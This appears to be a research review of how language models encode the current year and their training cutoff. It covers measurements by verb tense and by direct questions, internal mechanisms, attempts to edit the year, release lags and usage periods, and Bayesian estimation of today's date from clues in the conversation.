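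The period before a model's cutoff that it knows only thinly seems to be fairly short. *TiEBe* (2025), which tests recall of world events, found that accuracy was roughly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for those from 2023 onward, in models with stated cutoffs from 2023 to August 2024. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) reports that performance on medical questions declines as the questions become more recent, and attributes this to stronger memorization of older knowledge.

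A model can also be out of date about which events are the most recent. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asks models which city hosted the most recent Olympics. A model that names PyeongChang for the Winter Games is answering as if the year were between 2018 and 2021. The paper also tests verb tense as a way to estimate a model's cutoff.

None of these studies tests whether thin coverage leads models to report an early cutoff, so that link remains an inference. Thin coverage also cannot be the whole explanation. Pęzik and colleagues list a stated cutoff of July 2024 for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, but both gave September 2021. That is GPT-3.5's stated cutoff, so they may be repeating a date from old ChatGPT replies in their training data. In either case, a model with no reliable information about its cutoff should assume that the cutoff is later than it seems.

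### How much accuracy falls after the cutoff

Temporal misalignment is a mismatch between the period a model's data comes from and the period it is used in, which makes the model less accurate. The first large measurements used models that are now obsolete. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two models of the same size on equal amounts of text. The first model's text ended in September 2017, while the second's included text from 2018 and 2019. When both were tested on new text from those two years, the first model's perplexity was 6% higher for one set of news articles, 8% for scientific abstracts and 16% for a larger news collection. The difference grew with time, fastest for names and numbers, and making the model larger did not remove it.

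In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues measured the effect on eight practical tasks by fine-tuning GPT-2 on labelled examples from one period and testing it on examples from another. Over five years, its F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 100, fell by as much as 40 points on identifying a US politician's party from a tweet and by about 1 point on predicting a review's star rating. Some of the loss on tweets came from a change in who was tweeting, since Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones two to one in 2015 and the ratio had reversed by 2020.

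Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, repeated the basic experiment on recent web data. They trained a separate small model on the text of each year and tested it on every other year. If L(s, t) is the prediction error in year t of a model trained on year s, the cost of the mismatch is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Performance dropped steadily as the gap between the training year and the test year grew. The drop was larger when a model was trained on an earlier year and tested on a later one than the other way round, and people always use a model after its training data was collected.

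FinCutBench shows that the loss of factual knowledge can be large in current commercial models. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 50.2 percentage points lower for June to September 2026 than for September to December 2025. Accuracy fell by only 3.9 points in four older models whose training data could not have contained any of the answers, so harder questions explain little of Astra's drop. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell by just 10.1 points, but it answered only about a third of the questions correctly over the whole period, so its accuracy had much less room to fall. These losses cannot be compared directly with the perplexity figures from 2021, so they do not show whether the problem has grown.

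The loss is largest when a model has to rely on memory. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large US companies. It recalled 87% of the figures published in the months before its decline began and 31% of those published after its boundary. When the researchers instead gave it earlier financial reports and asked for a forecast, its errors did not grow reliably more than an older model's.

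## How a model represents the current year

The date a model's knowledge ends does not settle which year the model treats as the present, and the model may treat different years as the present in different things it writes. Suze van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University tested this in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, published in August 2026. They measured a model's current year in two ways, looked for how the model represents each one internally, and tried to change both. They used English prompts and open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters.

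### Measuring the year by tense and by asking

One measure uses verb tense. After the words "In 1960 there", a model will probably continue with "was", and after "In 2040 there", with "will". The researchers gave each model the prompt "In {year} there" for every year in a range and added up the probabilities of five possible next words:

P_past(y) = P(was) + P(were)

P_future(y) = P(is) + P(are) + P(will)

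The associative current year is the first year y for which a model gives the past forms less probability than the present and future forms combined, or P_past(y) < P_future(y). If a model gives the past forms 60% and the others 30% for 2022, but 40% and 50% for 2023, its associative current year is 2023. P_future includes the present forms because English often uses them for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". Each of the 13 models tested gave the five words a combined probability of more than 90% on average.

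The other measure, the declarative current year, is the average year a model gives in reply to ten prompts, rounded to a whole year. The prompts include "As of today, what is the year?" and "Write a short summary, log the current year at the top." Base models, which have had only pretraining, do not reliably follow such requests, so they get text to continue instead, such as "Today, the year is". The model always picks its most probable token, so its replies are not random.

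The associative current year was a good estimate of when a base model's pretraining data ends. Across 13 base models, including versions of Pythia, OLMo and Llama 3, it was off by 0.85 years on average. The perplexity method from *Dated Data* was off by 2.71 years on the same models, though that method identifies the best-fitting version of Wikipedia, not the end of the data. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose data ends in December 2023, perplexity gave May 2019 and verb tense gave 2022.

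The associative year was too early for eight of the 13 models, correct for four and too late for one. Models also tend to give too early a date when asked for their training cutoff. Thin coverage of recent months in the training data could explain why both dates tend to be early.

Adding a month to the prompt, as in "In 2023 March there", reduced the average error only slightly, to nine months. More than half of the total error came from OLMo 2 7B, which the test dated to January 2029, about five years too late. Without that model, the average error was under five months, so the monthly version is usually more precise but can fail badly.

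The switch in tense also appeared with six other openings and with twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019" and "The mood is celebratory in 2019", so it did not depend on the exact wording.

### How training sets the two years

OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2, is convenient for studying this question because Ai2 has released its training data and many intermediate versions. Ai2 pretrained it in two stages, first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture.

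The researchers took a sample of the text from each stage and counted how often each of the five verb forms directly followed "In {year} there". They also made a looser count of verb forms that appeared anywhere in the same sentence as "in {year}". They then applied the crossing rule to the counts as if they were a model's probabilities:

| | Year after the first stage | Year after the second stage |
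|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Count of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Count within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

When the training text changed, the models' associative years and the counts all moved to later years. Within each stage, the associative years were fairly stable, and post-training hardly changed them.

At the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 1B's declarative year averaged 2011 across the ten prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the model gave its chosen year a probability of only about 6%. After supervised fine-tuning, all ten prompts produced 2023, with an average probability of 60%. Later post-training barely changed the year.

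Fine-tuning could have this effect because it teaches the model to answer questions, or because the example answers contain particular years, most often 2023. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers fine-tuned new versions of the 1B model on altered data.

One model was fine-tuned without years, using only the 76% of examples that contained no number of 1000 or more. This model gave 2021 for every prompt that produced a year, with a probability of 19%. A control model fine-tuned on the full data gave 2023 with a probability of 47.5%. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the replies consistent, but not to make the model answer 2023.

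Researchers fine-tuned eight versions of a model on examples in which they had added a constant to the four-digit numbers. With a shift of 18, for instance, 2023 became 2041. The target years ranged from 1988 to 2223. Seven versions gave exactly the target year as the current year, and the eighth gave 2030 instead of 2029.

The year a chat model gives when asked can therefore come largely from its fine-tuning examples. If a developer reuses old examples with a newer base model, the model may give an old year even though its training data covers later events. The experiments did not test this case, but the results with shifted years suggest it.

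### Looking for the year inside the model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each token has a state, a long list of numbers that the layers update one after another. In each layer, a part called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and another part, the MLP, transforms each token's state separately.

The Stanford team searched the states of OLMo 2 7B for a single direction that carries the year's effect on tense. The value along a direction is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. To test a direction, they ran the model on two prompts, such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there". They then copied the value along that direction from the 2040 run into the 1960 run and checked whether the verb changed to the future tense.

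This worked in layers 4 to 22, at the last token of the year. A randomly chosen direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of test pairs, the same share in which the tense should not change. The search also failed in a model with random weights, so the direction must reflect something learned in training.

In early layers, the direction did not distinguish years from other numbers. Values copied from sums such as "4 − 3 + 1741 is" changed the tense as expected in more than 90% of cases in several of those layers, but rarely did so in the last layers. The early layers seem to treat all numbers that look like years the same way, while later layers depend more on whether the number is a date.

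The researchers then switched off attention or the MLPs at one token, five layers at a time. The tense changed most when they did this in the early layers at the year's tokens or in the late layers at the end of the prompt. Earlier research on how models recall facts found a similar pattern. A model first gathers information about a thing at the tokens of its name, then passes it to the position where the model writes the answer.

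The researchers found no such pattern for the declarative year. They used four wordings, asking for either today's date or the current year, each as a question and as a label to fill in, and put ten different sets of examples before each wording. The parts of the model that mattered varied with the wording. Switching off the MLPs at the first token often had the largest effect, even when that token had nothing to do with time. Models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first token whatever it is, so this effect is weak evidence about how they handle dates.

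The positive result for tense is stronger evidence than the negative result for the declarative year. For the declarative prompts, the researchers only switched off parts of the model and did not search for a direction, so they may have missed a shared mechanism.

### Attempts to change the year

If a model had one internal setting for the current year, changing it should change both measures. The researchers tried three methods on OLMo 2 1B.

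The system prompt read "The current year is" followed by one of 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250. After ordinary fine-tuning, the declarative year matched the target 50.7% of the time. After fine-tuning with a system prompt that gave the year as 2023, it matched 94.6% of the time and was off by 0.45 years on average. Models evidently learn to use a stated year when their fine-tuning examples include one.

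The associative year matched the target only 1.7% of the time, or for about six of the 351 years. It always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so a match was possible only when the target happened to fall in that range. (Another table in the paper gives the two rates as 94.0% and 2.0%, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

**Fine-tuning on shifted years.** The eight models described above gave the intended declarative year almost perfectly, but their associative year matched the target only for 2029. For the targets 2041 and 2058, the associative year moved forward to 2040 and 2050 respectively, while for all four targets before 2020 it stayed at 2020. Pretraining text contains many past-tense sentences about past years and much less about years such as 2040, which may be why fine-tuning could move the associative year forward but not back. For the target 2223, the associative year was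 2022, apparently because the target was too far away.

**Editing the weights.** Some methods change a small set of weights to alter a particular association while leaving the rest of the model alone. The researchers used one such method, ROME, to change the model's statement of the current year and another, MEMIT, to change its links between years and tenses. The ROME edits set the declarative year to each of the eight targets, and the MEMIT edits brought the associative year within six years of every target. Neither method changed the year that the other was used to edit.

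The results for two of the targets show the pattern:

| Method | Declarative year, target 2041 | Associative year, target 2041 | Declarative year, target 1988 | Associative year, target 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the prompt, after fine-tuning with a dated prompt | 2041 | 2024 | 1988 | 2022 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 2041 | 2040 | 1988 | 2020 |
| Edit to the declarative year | 2041 | 2020 | 1988 | 2023 |
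| Edit to the associative year | 2023 | 2041 | 2023 | 1988 |

Shifted fine-tuning seems to succeed on both measures for 2041, but the crossing rule only finds the first year in which the future forms win. The researchers also checked the tenses over the whole range Y from 1900 to 2250. For a target year c, the right tense group is past for every year before c and future from c onward. If P gives the share of probability in each group, the score is

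ACE = −(1/|Y|) Σ log P(right tense group | y), summed over the years y in Y

Using natural logarithms, a perfect model scores 0, and a model that gives both groups equal probability for every year scores about 0.69. The model with shifted years scored 1.24 for the target 2041, which is worse than the equal-probability score, although its crossing year was only one year off. The MEMIT edits scored 0.10 or less for all eight targets, so they changed the tenses throughout the range.

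No result is reported for a model with both edits. Two separate edits might well produce matching years, but a developer would then have to keep two settings consistent, and there could be other settings that neither measure detects.

The team also tried the prompting method on newer models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. The table gives the share of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly:

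| Model | Declarative year matched | Associative year matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

These results qualify the conclusion from OLMo. A prompt moved the largest Qwen model's associative year to the exact target more than half the time, and two smaller models matched the associative year more often than the declarative one. Size does not explain the differences, since Gemma 3 27B did worse than the 12B version on both measures. Some low declarative scores may also overstate the failure, because that measure averages ten replies and a single outlier can prevent a match. Still, no model matched both years reliably.

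A different kind of fine-tuning, on generated documents, might do better. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared ways of giving a model a false fact, mainly using Llama 3.3 70B. They got the best results by fine-tuning the model on 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, all written as if the fact were true. A persuasive system prompt made the model use the fact in related tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when told to examine its beliefs or when another model argued against it. Weight editing rarely produced a consistent belief.

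The Stanford team did not try this method on the current year. It seems promising, because documents written as if in 2030 would name 2030 as the present and use the past tense for 2028. But Slocum and colleagues found that facts that contradicted basic world knowledge remained fragile, so a date a year or two after the cutoff would probably be easier to establish than 1988.

### Belief about the date or habit of language

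If the associative year is a belief, a model that correctly replies "2026" might still use an older date when calculating someone's age or deciding whether a deadline has passed. If it only affects wording, the worst result may be an odd choice of tense.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating a model's internal representation as a belief. The representation should be accurate where we would expect the model to know the truth, and coherent, so that rephrasing a statement does not change the result. It should also work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it to decide what to write. The conditions are meant for representations of whether a sentence is true, but they are also useful for representations of the current year.

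The associative year is a fairly accurate estimate of when the training data ends, which is not today's date, and it is stable across sentence templates. But changing either the associative or the declarative year makes the two disagree, and a model that answers "2041" but uses verb tenses as if it were 2024 does not represent the date coherently.

It also fails when the prompt names an event instead of a year. The researchers gave OLMo 2 models openings such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to the 2028 Games. The models strongly preferred the past tense, even for events that were in the future when their training data ended. A model that knew the event's date and compared it with the present should have chosen the future tense. The test cannot show whether the models failed to make this comparison or did not know the dates, but they preferred the past tense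 for every event, including famous ones.

The models' answers about facts that change regularly did not point to a consistent year either. The researchers asked for the latest holder of each of 18 titles and offices, wording each question three ways. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time. After fine-tuning, the models gave the current answer 25% of the time and refused to answer 54% of the time.

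The evidence for the last condition is incomplete. Changing the year's state inside the model changes its choice of verb, so the model uses that information for tense. Nobody has shown that it uses the associative year for anything else. A direct test would be to edit the associative year and then ask the model how old people are or who currently holds an office. The one related result is that such an edit does not change the declarative year.

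The word counts make the habit explanation even more plausible, since a table of counts gives nearly the same year and clearly has no beliefs. But a model could still form a real belief from the same statistics. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue that a system trained only to predict text may still track the truth as a means to that end. For now, the associative year looks more like a habit of language than a belief about the date.

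Other tests of a model's sense of the present give different results. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They expected a model to distinguish years most sharply around its present, as people do. By that measure, the present was 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, while most of the smaller models had no clear present. The researchers warn that other properties of the numbers affect these estimates, so the Llama result is not good evidence that the model treats 2010 as the present.

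Models respond to a current date stated in the prompt when a task directly requires them to use it. Zhang and Rayz (2025), in *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference*, gave four models a passage with the names removed, a "current time" such as 1905, and an event from the passage, and had them rate how close the event was to the current time. The ratings peaked at the stated time and fell for earlier and later events, though less regularly beyond 50 years. The stated date may work here, though it usually fails to change verb tense, because this task requires little more than comparing two dates in the prompt.

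### How a year in the question selects an answer

A model also has to handle dates other than the current year. When a question names a year, the model has to pick the answer that is valid for that year from the several entries of the record A(q) stored in its weights.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, found some of the parts of the model involved. Attention consists of many units called heads, and a few of them mattered for questions about a particular year but not for facts that never change. Switching off two heads in Llama 2 7B reduced the average probability of the right answer from 29.7% to 25.6% for year-specific facts, but only from 61.8% to 61.7% for unchanging facts. The drop for year-specific facts is small, so other parts of the model must be responsible for most of the process.

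*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) follows the year's effect through the whole model. It compares pairs of prompts that differ only in the year, using questions that the model answered correctly for both years. For example, the correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, and for "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" it is Juventus. Without a year, the prompt has several correct completions.

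To find where the model uses the year, researchers blocked attention from one part of the prompt to the year and measured how much less probable the right answer became. Blocking it from Ronaldo's name in the early and middle layers lowered that probability, as did blocking it from the last word, "for", from the middle layers onward. Blocking it from "played" had little effect. The year therefore reaches the answer by two routes, one through Ronaldo's name and one through the last word.

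In the early and middle layers, information from "2010" moves into the tokens of the subject, Ronaldo's name. The researchers copied the state of the name's last token from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt. This made Real Madrid more likely and Juventus less likely, while the answers for other years hardly changed.

The state copied from "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo" is mostly specific to Ronaldo in that year. The researchers also estimated a general mark for 2010 from other people and organisations. Adding this mark to the subject's state had at most about a quarter of the effect of copying the state.

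The rest of the question determines what the model reads from that state. Changing "played for" to "was attending" had a much larger effect than changing the year on which attention heads read the name. The researchers then took the heads most sensitive to the change in wording and removed what they had read from the name. This changed the top answer for 52% to 67% of prompts, depending on the model. Doing the same to comparable random heads changed it for 8% to 12%.

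The model also carries the year directly to the last word of the prompt, without going through Ronaldo's name. This signal does not favour either club until the MLPs in the upper layers turn it into a preference for the right one. Adding the 2010 signal at the last word of the 2020 prompt recovered 37% to 49% of the difference between the two prompts in how strongly the model preferred one club over the other. When the researchers held the MLPs at that position fixed, adding the signal recovered almost nothing.

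The two routes work in parallel. With only one open, the model still gained some preference for the right answer on most questions, and the gains from each route alone added up to roughly the gain with both open. Weakening the subject route did not strengthen the direct route. Together, the two routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's effect, and the rest required other positions in the prompt to read the year.

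How much each route contributes depends on the type of fact. The subject route provided 64% to 75% of the combined gain for political and other offices, but only 20% to 46% for membership of a sports team. A question like the one about Ronaldo therefore usually depends more on the direct route. This difference appeared in all four models, but the study does not explain it.

Niwa and colleagues tested open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using English prompts that all had the same form. Word order matters because a token can receive information only from tokens before it. In "Which team did Ronaldo play for in 2010?", the name comes before the year and so cannot receive information from it. The subject route in its tested form is therefore unavailable, and nobody has shown how the model makes up for this. Information from a date in the system prompt could travel by both routes,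 since it comes before the user's question, but these experiments did not test system-prompt dates.

The experiments also concern the date given in the question, not the current date. A model can choose correctly between Real Madrid and Juventus when the question includes the year and still use the wrong year when the question contains "now" instead. Replacing "now" with an explicit date, the remedy mentioned earlier, therefore works only if that date is the correct current date.

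Researchers can also make a model keep more strictly to a stated date by changing its internal states. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, looked for patterns in the states of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5-27B that were more active when the models answered from the viewpoint of a past date than when they used hindsight. They then strengthened these patterns while the models answered other questions. Some were about which companies a firm would want to buy in the two years after a date set about a year before a real takeover became public.

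The models named the actual target less often and kept more than 90% of their usual scores on two tests of general ability. Weakening the patterns linked to hindsight had no useful effect. Strengthening one Qwen pattern seemed to help partly because it confused the model about which period the question concerned. A drop in hindsight alone therefore does not show that a model has worked out the correct date.

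## Estimating the date when none is given

A model with no date in its context can still infer that the current date is no earlier than the end of its training data, because nobody can use a model before its developer has collected that data. The end of the training data is a poor estimate because the real date is always later. Models tend to give it anyway, as the fine-tuned OLMo 2 models did in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*.

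A better estimate adds the time that has probably passed since:

current date = cutoff + release lag + time in use so far

The time since the cutoff is the release lag, which runs from the cutoff to the model's release, plus the time in use, which runs from the release to the user's question. A model can't learn either from its training data, because both come after the data ends, but it can learn how long earlier models took to come out and how long people used them.

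If a model misjudges its cutoff, its estimate of the current date will be off by the same amount. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Grok-4 put its cutoff a year too early, so it would also put the current date a year too early, even if it estimated the lag and the time in use correctly.

### How long developers take to release a model

Developers publish both the cutoff and the release date for many models. The cutoffs below come mostly from product pages such as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro*. For Gemma 4, the release date is the month Google placed it on the EU market (Google, 2026). Each lag starts on the last day of the cutoff month.

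| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 18 November 2025 | almost 10 |
| Gemma 4 | January 2025 | April 2026 | 14 |

Even a release date can be vague by a few days, though this hardly matters when the lags in the table differ by a year. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra only to selected organisations on 3 September, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would get it "in the coming days".

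Part of the variation arises because developers release several models with the same cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Sonnet 5 has the same cutoff. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date on which each current model may retire, which for the Fable models is exactly a year after release. If the same holds for the others, Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April 2026, two and a half months after the cutoff, and Sonnet 5 on 30 June, five months after it. The next group of models also shares a cutoff. In October, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave June 2026 for all four models in the line-up, and Anthropic later listed the same month for Fable 5.2.

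The lag also depends on which cutoff the developer means. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the two cutoffs mentioned earlier, February and July 2025. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) dates the model's first published prompt to 15 October 2025, which is seven and a half months after the first cutoff and two and a half after the second. The model can use either lag if it adds it to the cutoff it was measured from. Adding the longer lag to the later cutoff would put the release in March 2026, five months late.

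The choice matters even more for some models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives the same two dates as Google does for 3.8 Flash, March 2026 in general and January 2025 for some subjects. The model came out in August 2026, so its lag is four to five months in general and about a year and a half for those subjects.

A model that learns about the lag between cutoff and release from its training text may learn outdated figures. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* observed in 2025 that developers' cutoffs were getting closer to their release dates. If that continues, a model that relies on its predecessors' lags will overestimate its own. But the trend doesn't hold for every developer. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4, both released after that paper, had lags of almost ten months and fourteen months.

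### How long people go on using it

Many older Claude models have a date in their names that is close to their release date, and Anthropic publishes the day each one retired. Opus 4.1 was available for 12 months, Opus 3 for 22 and Haiku 3 for 25. Every retired model with a dated name was available for at least a year.

Google replaces some models much faster. It released the preview of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and discontinued it four months later, on 26 March 2026. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted about two months, until Google began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026. A downloaded copy of Gemma 4, however, has no retirement date, and someone could still be running it in 2030.

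These figures show how long a model was available, but people may use it much more in some months than in others. If use stayed level for 12 months, the average question would arrive six months after release, but if use fell steadily to zero over that period, the average would be four months.

One reason to lean towards the longer figures is that a model mostly has to estimate the date in programs that call it through the API, since Anthropic's apps supply the date. These programs can keep using the same model until it is retired, long after the apps have moved on to a newer one.

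Long-lived models receive more of the questions. Suppose a developer keeps half its models in use for 4 months and half for 24, and each model receives the same number of questions per month. The average model lasts 14 months, half of which is 7. But the long-lived models receive six sevenths of all questions, so the average time a model has been in use when someone asks a question is (1/7 × 2) + (6/7 × 12), or about 10.6 months. A developer that wants the most accurate answers over all questions should use 10.6 months rather than 7.

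### A worked estimate

Suppose a model's training data ends on 30 June 2026. The model is equally likely to be released 2, 6 or 10 months later, and people then use it at a steady rate for 12 months. The average release lag is 6 months, and the average use comes 6 months after release, so the mean current date is 12 months after the data ends, at the end of June 2027.

To get the probability of each year, count how many of the 12 months of use fall in it:

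| Lag | Period of use | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | September 2026 to August 2027 | 4/12 | 8/12 | 0 |
| 6 months | January to December 2027 | 0 | 12/12 | 0 |
| 10 months | May 2027 to April 2028 | 0 | 8/12 | 4/12 |
| Average of the three | | 1/9 | 7/9 | 1/9 |

The year of the cutoff, which is what a model tends to give, has a probability of only 1/9. The following year has 7/9.

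If a model is instead released 2 months after its cutoff and used for only 4 months, every question arrives between September and December 2026. The year is then certainly 2026, and the mean elapsed time is 4 months. A rule such as "assume that more than a year has passed" is right for half of all questions in the first case and for none in the second. For Gemma 4, which came out 14 months after its cutoff, the rule was right from the first day.

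Claude Fable 5.1 falls between these cases. Its lag is 2 months, and Anthropic has promised to keep the model available until at least 1 September 2027. If use is steady until then, a third of the questions will come in 2026 and two thirds in 2027, and the mean elapsed time will be 8 months. More than a year will have passed for only one question in six. The model could not have learned its own lag in training, but the developer knows it on release day and could put it in the prompt.

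Log loss measures what a bad estimate costs. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the year that turned out to be right, so it is 0 for a forecast that was certain and correct, and large for one that almost ruled out the truth. If p is the true probability of each year and q is the forecast, the expected loss is

−Σ p(year) ln q(year)

In the first case, a forecast of 1/9, 7/9 and 1/9 has an expected loss of 0.68. No forecast can do better, because the remaining loss comes from real uncertainty about the lag and the time in use. A model that is fairly sure it is still 2026 and allows a little for delay might put 90% on 2026, 9% on 2027 and 1% on 2028. Its expected loss would be 2.40, which is worse than the 1.10 it would get by giving each year a probability of one third.

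The ranking reverses in the second case, where the year is certainly 2026. The 90% forecast has a log loss of 0.11, and the other has 2.20. So log loss can't determine in general whether a model should favour the year of its cutoff or the next one. That depends on how the developer releases and retires its models, and on the month of the cutoff. If the cutoff is at the end of December, a model released even one day later comes out in the next year.

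### What clues in the conversation add

A clue changes the estimate according to Bayes' rule:

P(year | clue) ∝ P(clue | year) × P(year)

Suppose the model in the first case sees a file with a save date of January 2027. If that date is right, the current year cannot be 2026, and the probabilities of the other two years stay in the same ratio, which gives 7/8 for 2027 and 1/8 for 2028. The result hardly changes if the date may be wrong. If such a file were one twentieth as likely to turn up in 2026 as in either later year, the probability of 2026 would still fall from 11% to 0.6%.

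The file shows only the earliest that today's date could be, because people also open old files. If the user called it "the report I saved last week", the model could estimate the date closely. It could do the same with a log whose last entry records the user's current session, though a log that someone pasted in for debugging might be months old.

Documents often mention future dates, so a model can't safely use the latest date in its context as the lower limit for today's date. For example, the latest date on the *Model deprecations* page is 9 November 2027, the earliest day on which Fable 5.2 may retire. But the page lists Sonnet 4.5 as already retired, on 30 November 2026, and Opus 4.5 as due to retire on 22 January 2027. If Anthropic keeps the statuses current, it last revised the page between those two dates. The lower limit is therefore 30 November 2026, almost a year before the latest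 date on the page, though the conversation could take place much later if the user saved a copy.

Dates can also be wrong. One online copy of Google's summary for Gemma 4 is titled "Gemma 4 2028 08 03", although the last update listed in the document is 31 July 2026, probably because someone typed the wrong year. In the worked example, use of the model ends in April 2028, so a date in August 2028 suggests that either the file name or the model's assumptions are wrong. The model can decide which by checking another date inside the document.

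An unfamiliar product is a weaker clue because, although it may be newer than the cutoff, it may also be old and obscure, or the user may have misspelled or invented the name. A version number seems to help, since a model that knows Fable 5 and reads about Fable 5.2 can infer at least one release in between. The elapsed time is harder to judge because the pace of releases can change. According to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the card for Gemini 3 Flash dates from December 2025 and the one for 3.5 Flash from May 2026. The cards for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash followed on 21 July, 13 August and 2 September. A model that assumed the earlier pace would greatly overestimate the time covered by those last three releases.

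Clues to the latest possible date are rarer. A prompt that describes a model as the newest was probably written before the next one came out, if the operator keeps the prompt up to date. Retirement gives a firmer limit, because requests to a retired Claude model fail on the platforms Anthropic runs. Any reply from Opus 4.1 on those platforms must date from before its retirement on 5 August 2026. The model seldom has that date available, but a developer can use it to estimate when an undated reply was written.

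To test this kind of inference, the blogger sphelps asked several assistants in May 2026 to treat the conversation as their only sample of the world after training, and to give the evidence and their confidence for each inference (*What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*). In Anthropic's web app, Claude Opus 4.7 concluded with high confidence from the date in Haiku 4.5's identifier that Haiku had shipped on or close to 1 October 2025. Haiku's first published prompt is dated two weeks later. In the coding tool Claude Code, Opus 4.7 found version 7.0 of the Linux kernel and took it as evidence of a recent release. It added that the number might be a typo or a quirk of that system, and that checking a second machine would settle this.

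This illustrates the reasoning but doesn't measure how well models estimate a missing date. The web app's prompt had already given Opus 4.7 the date, 9 May 2026, and its cutoff, the end of January. The model still listed the date as its top item to verify, because a test could use an invented one. sphelps also had no independent evidence that the assistants were reporting their hidden prompts accurately.

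### Can a model tell that an event came after its cutoff?

Several of these clues work only if the model can distinguish a new event from one it has forgotten or never learned. Forecasting experiments provide some evidence on whether models can do this. They use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

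*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models' forecasts on questions settled before their cutoff, which they had to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, with their forecasts on questions settled afterwards. GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. Because the drops in performance came at different times, a general increase in difficulty can't explain them. Human forecasters on Metaculus also scored about the same on both sets (0.232 and 0.243). The models averaged 0.11 before the cutoff and 0.24 after it, so they had been using what they remembered on the earlier questions.

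*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which used questions from prediction markets, found no such jump. Each Claude model's scores before and after its cutoff differed by no more than 0.03, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better after its cutoff (0.186) than before it (0.196). A difference appeared only when the researchers separated the markets by trading volume, a rough measure of how prominent each event was. Heavily traded questions were harder for the Claude models than lightly traded ones after the cutoff, but not before it.

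The two results are compatible if models never learned the outcomes of most obscure events, because they would then know about as little about those from before the cutoff as those from after it. This is an inference, since the studies used different questions and mostly different models. It suggests that a model with no memory of a World Cup final has good reason to think the match took place after the cutoff, but can infer very little about the date from having no memory of a local by-election.

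Models trained only on old texts allow a cleaner test, because their developers choose a cutoff and later histories describe events on both sides of it. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tests a classical Chinese model with a nominal cutoff of 1840 on a year-by-year history compiled in the twentieth century. It divides the model's surprisal, which is higher for text the model assigned a lower probability, by a modern model's surprisal on the same text. The ratio rose from 0.88 for the 1770s to 0.95 for the 1790s, 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.10 for the 1830s and 1.20 for the 1840s. The rise started well before 1840 because the court chronicles that make up much of the model's data on the period end in 1820.

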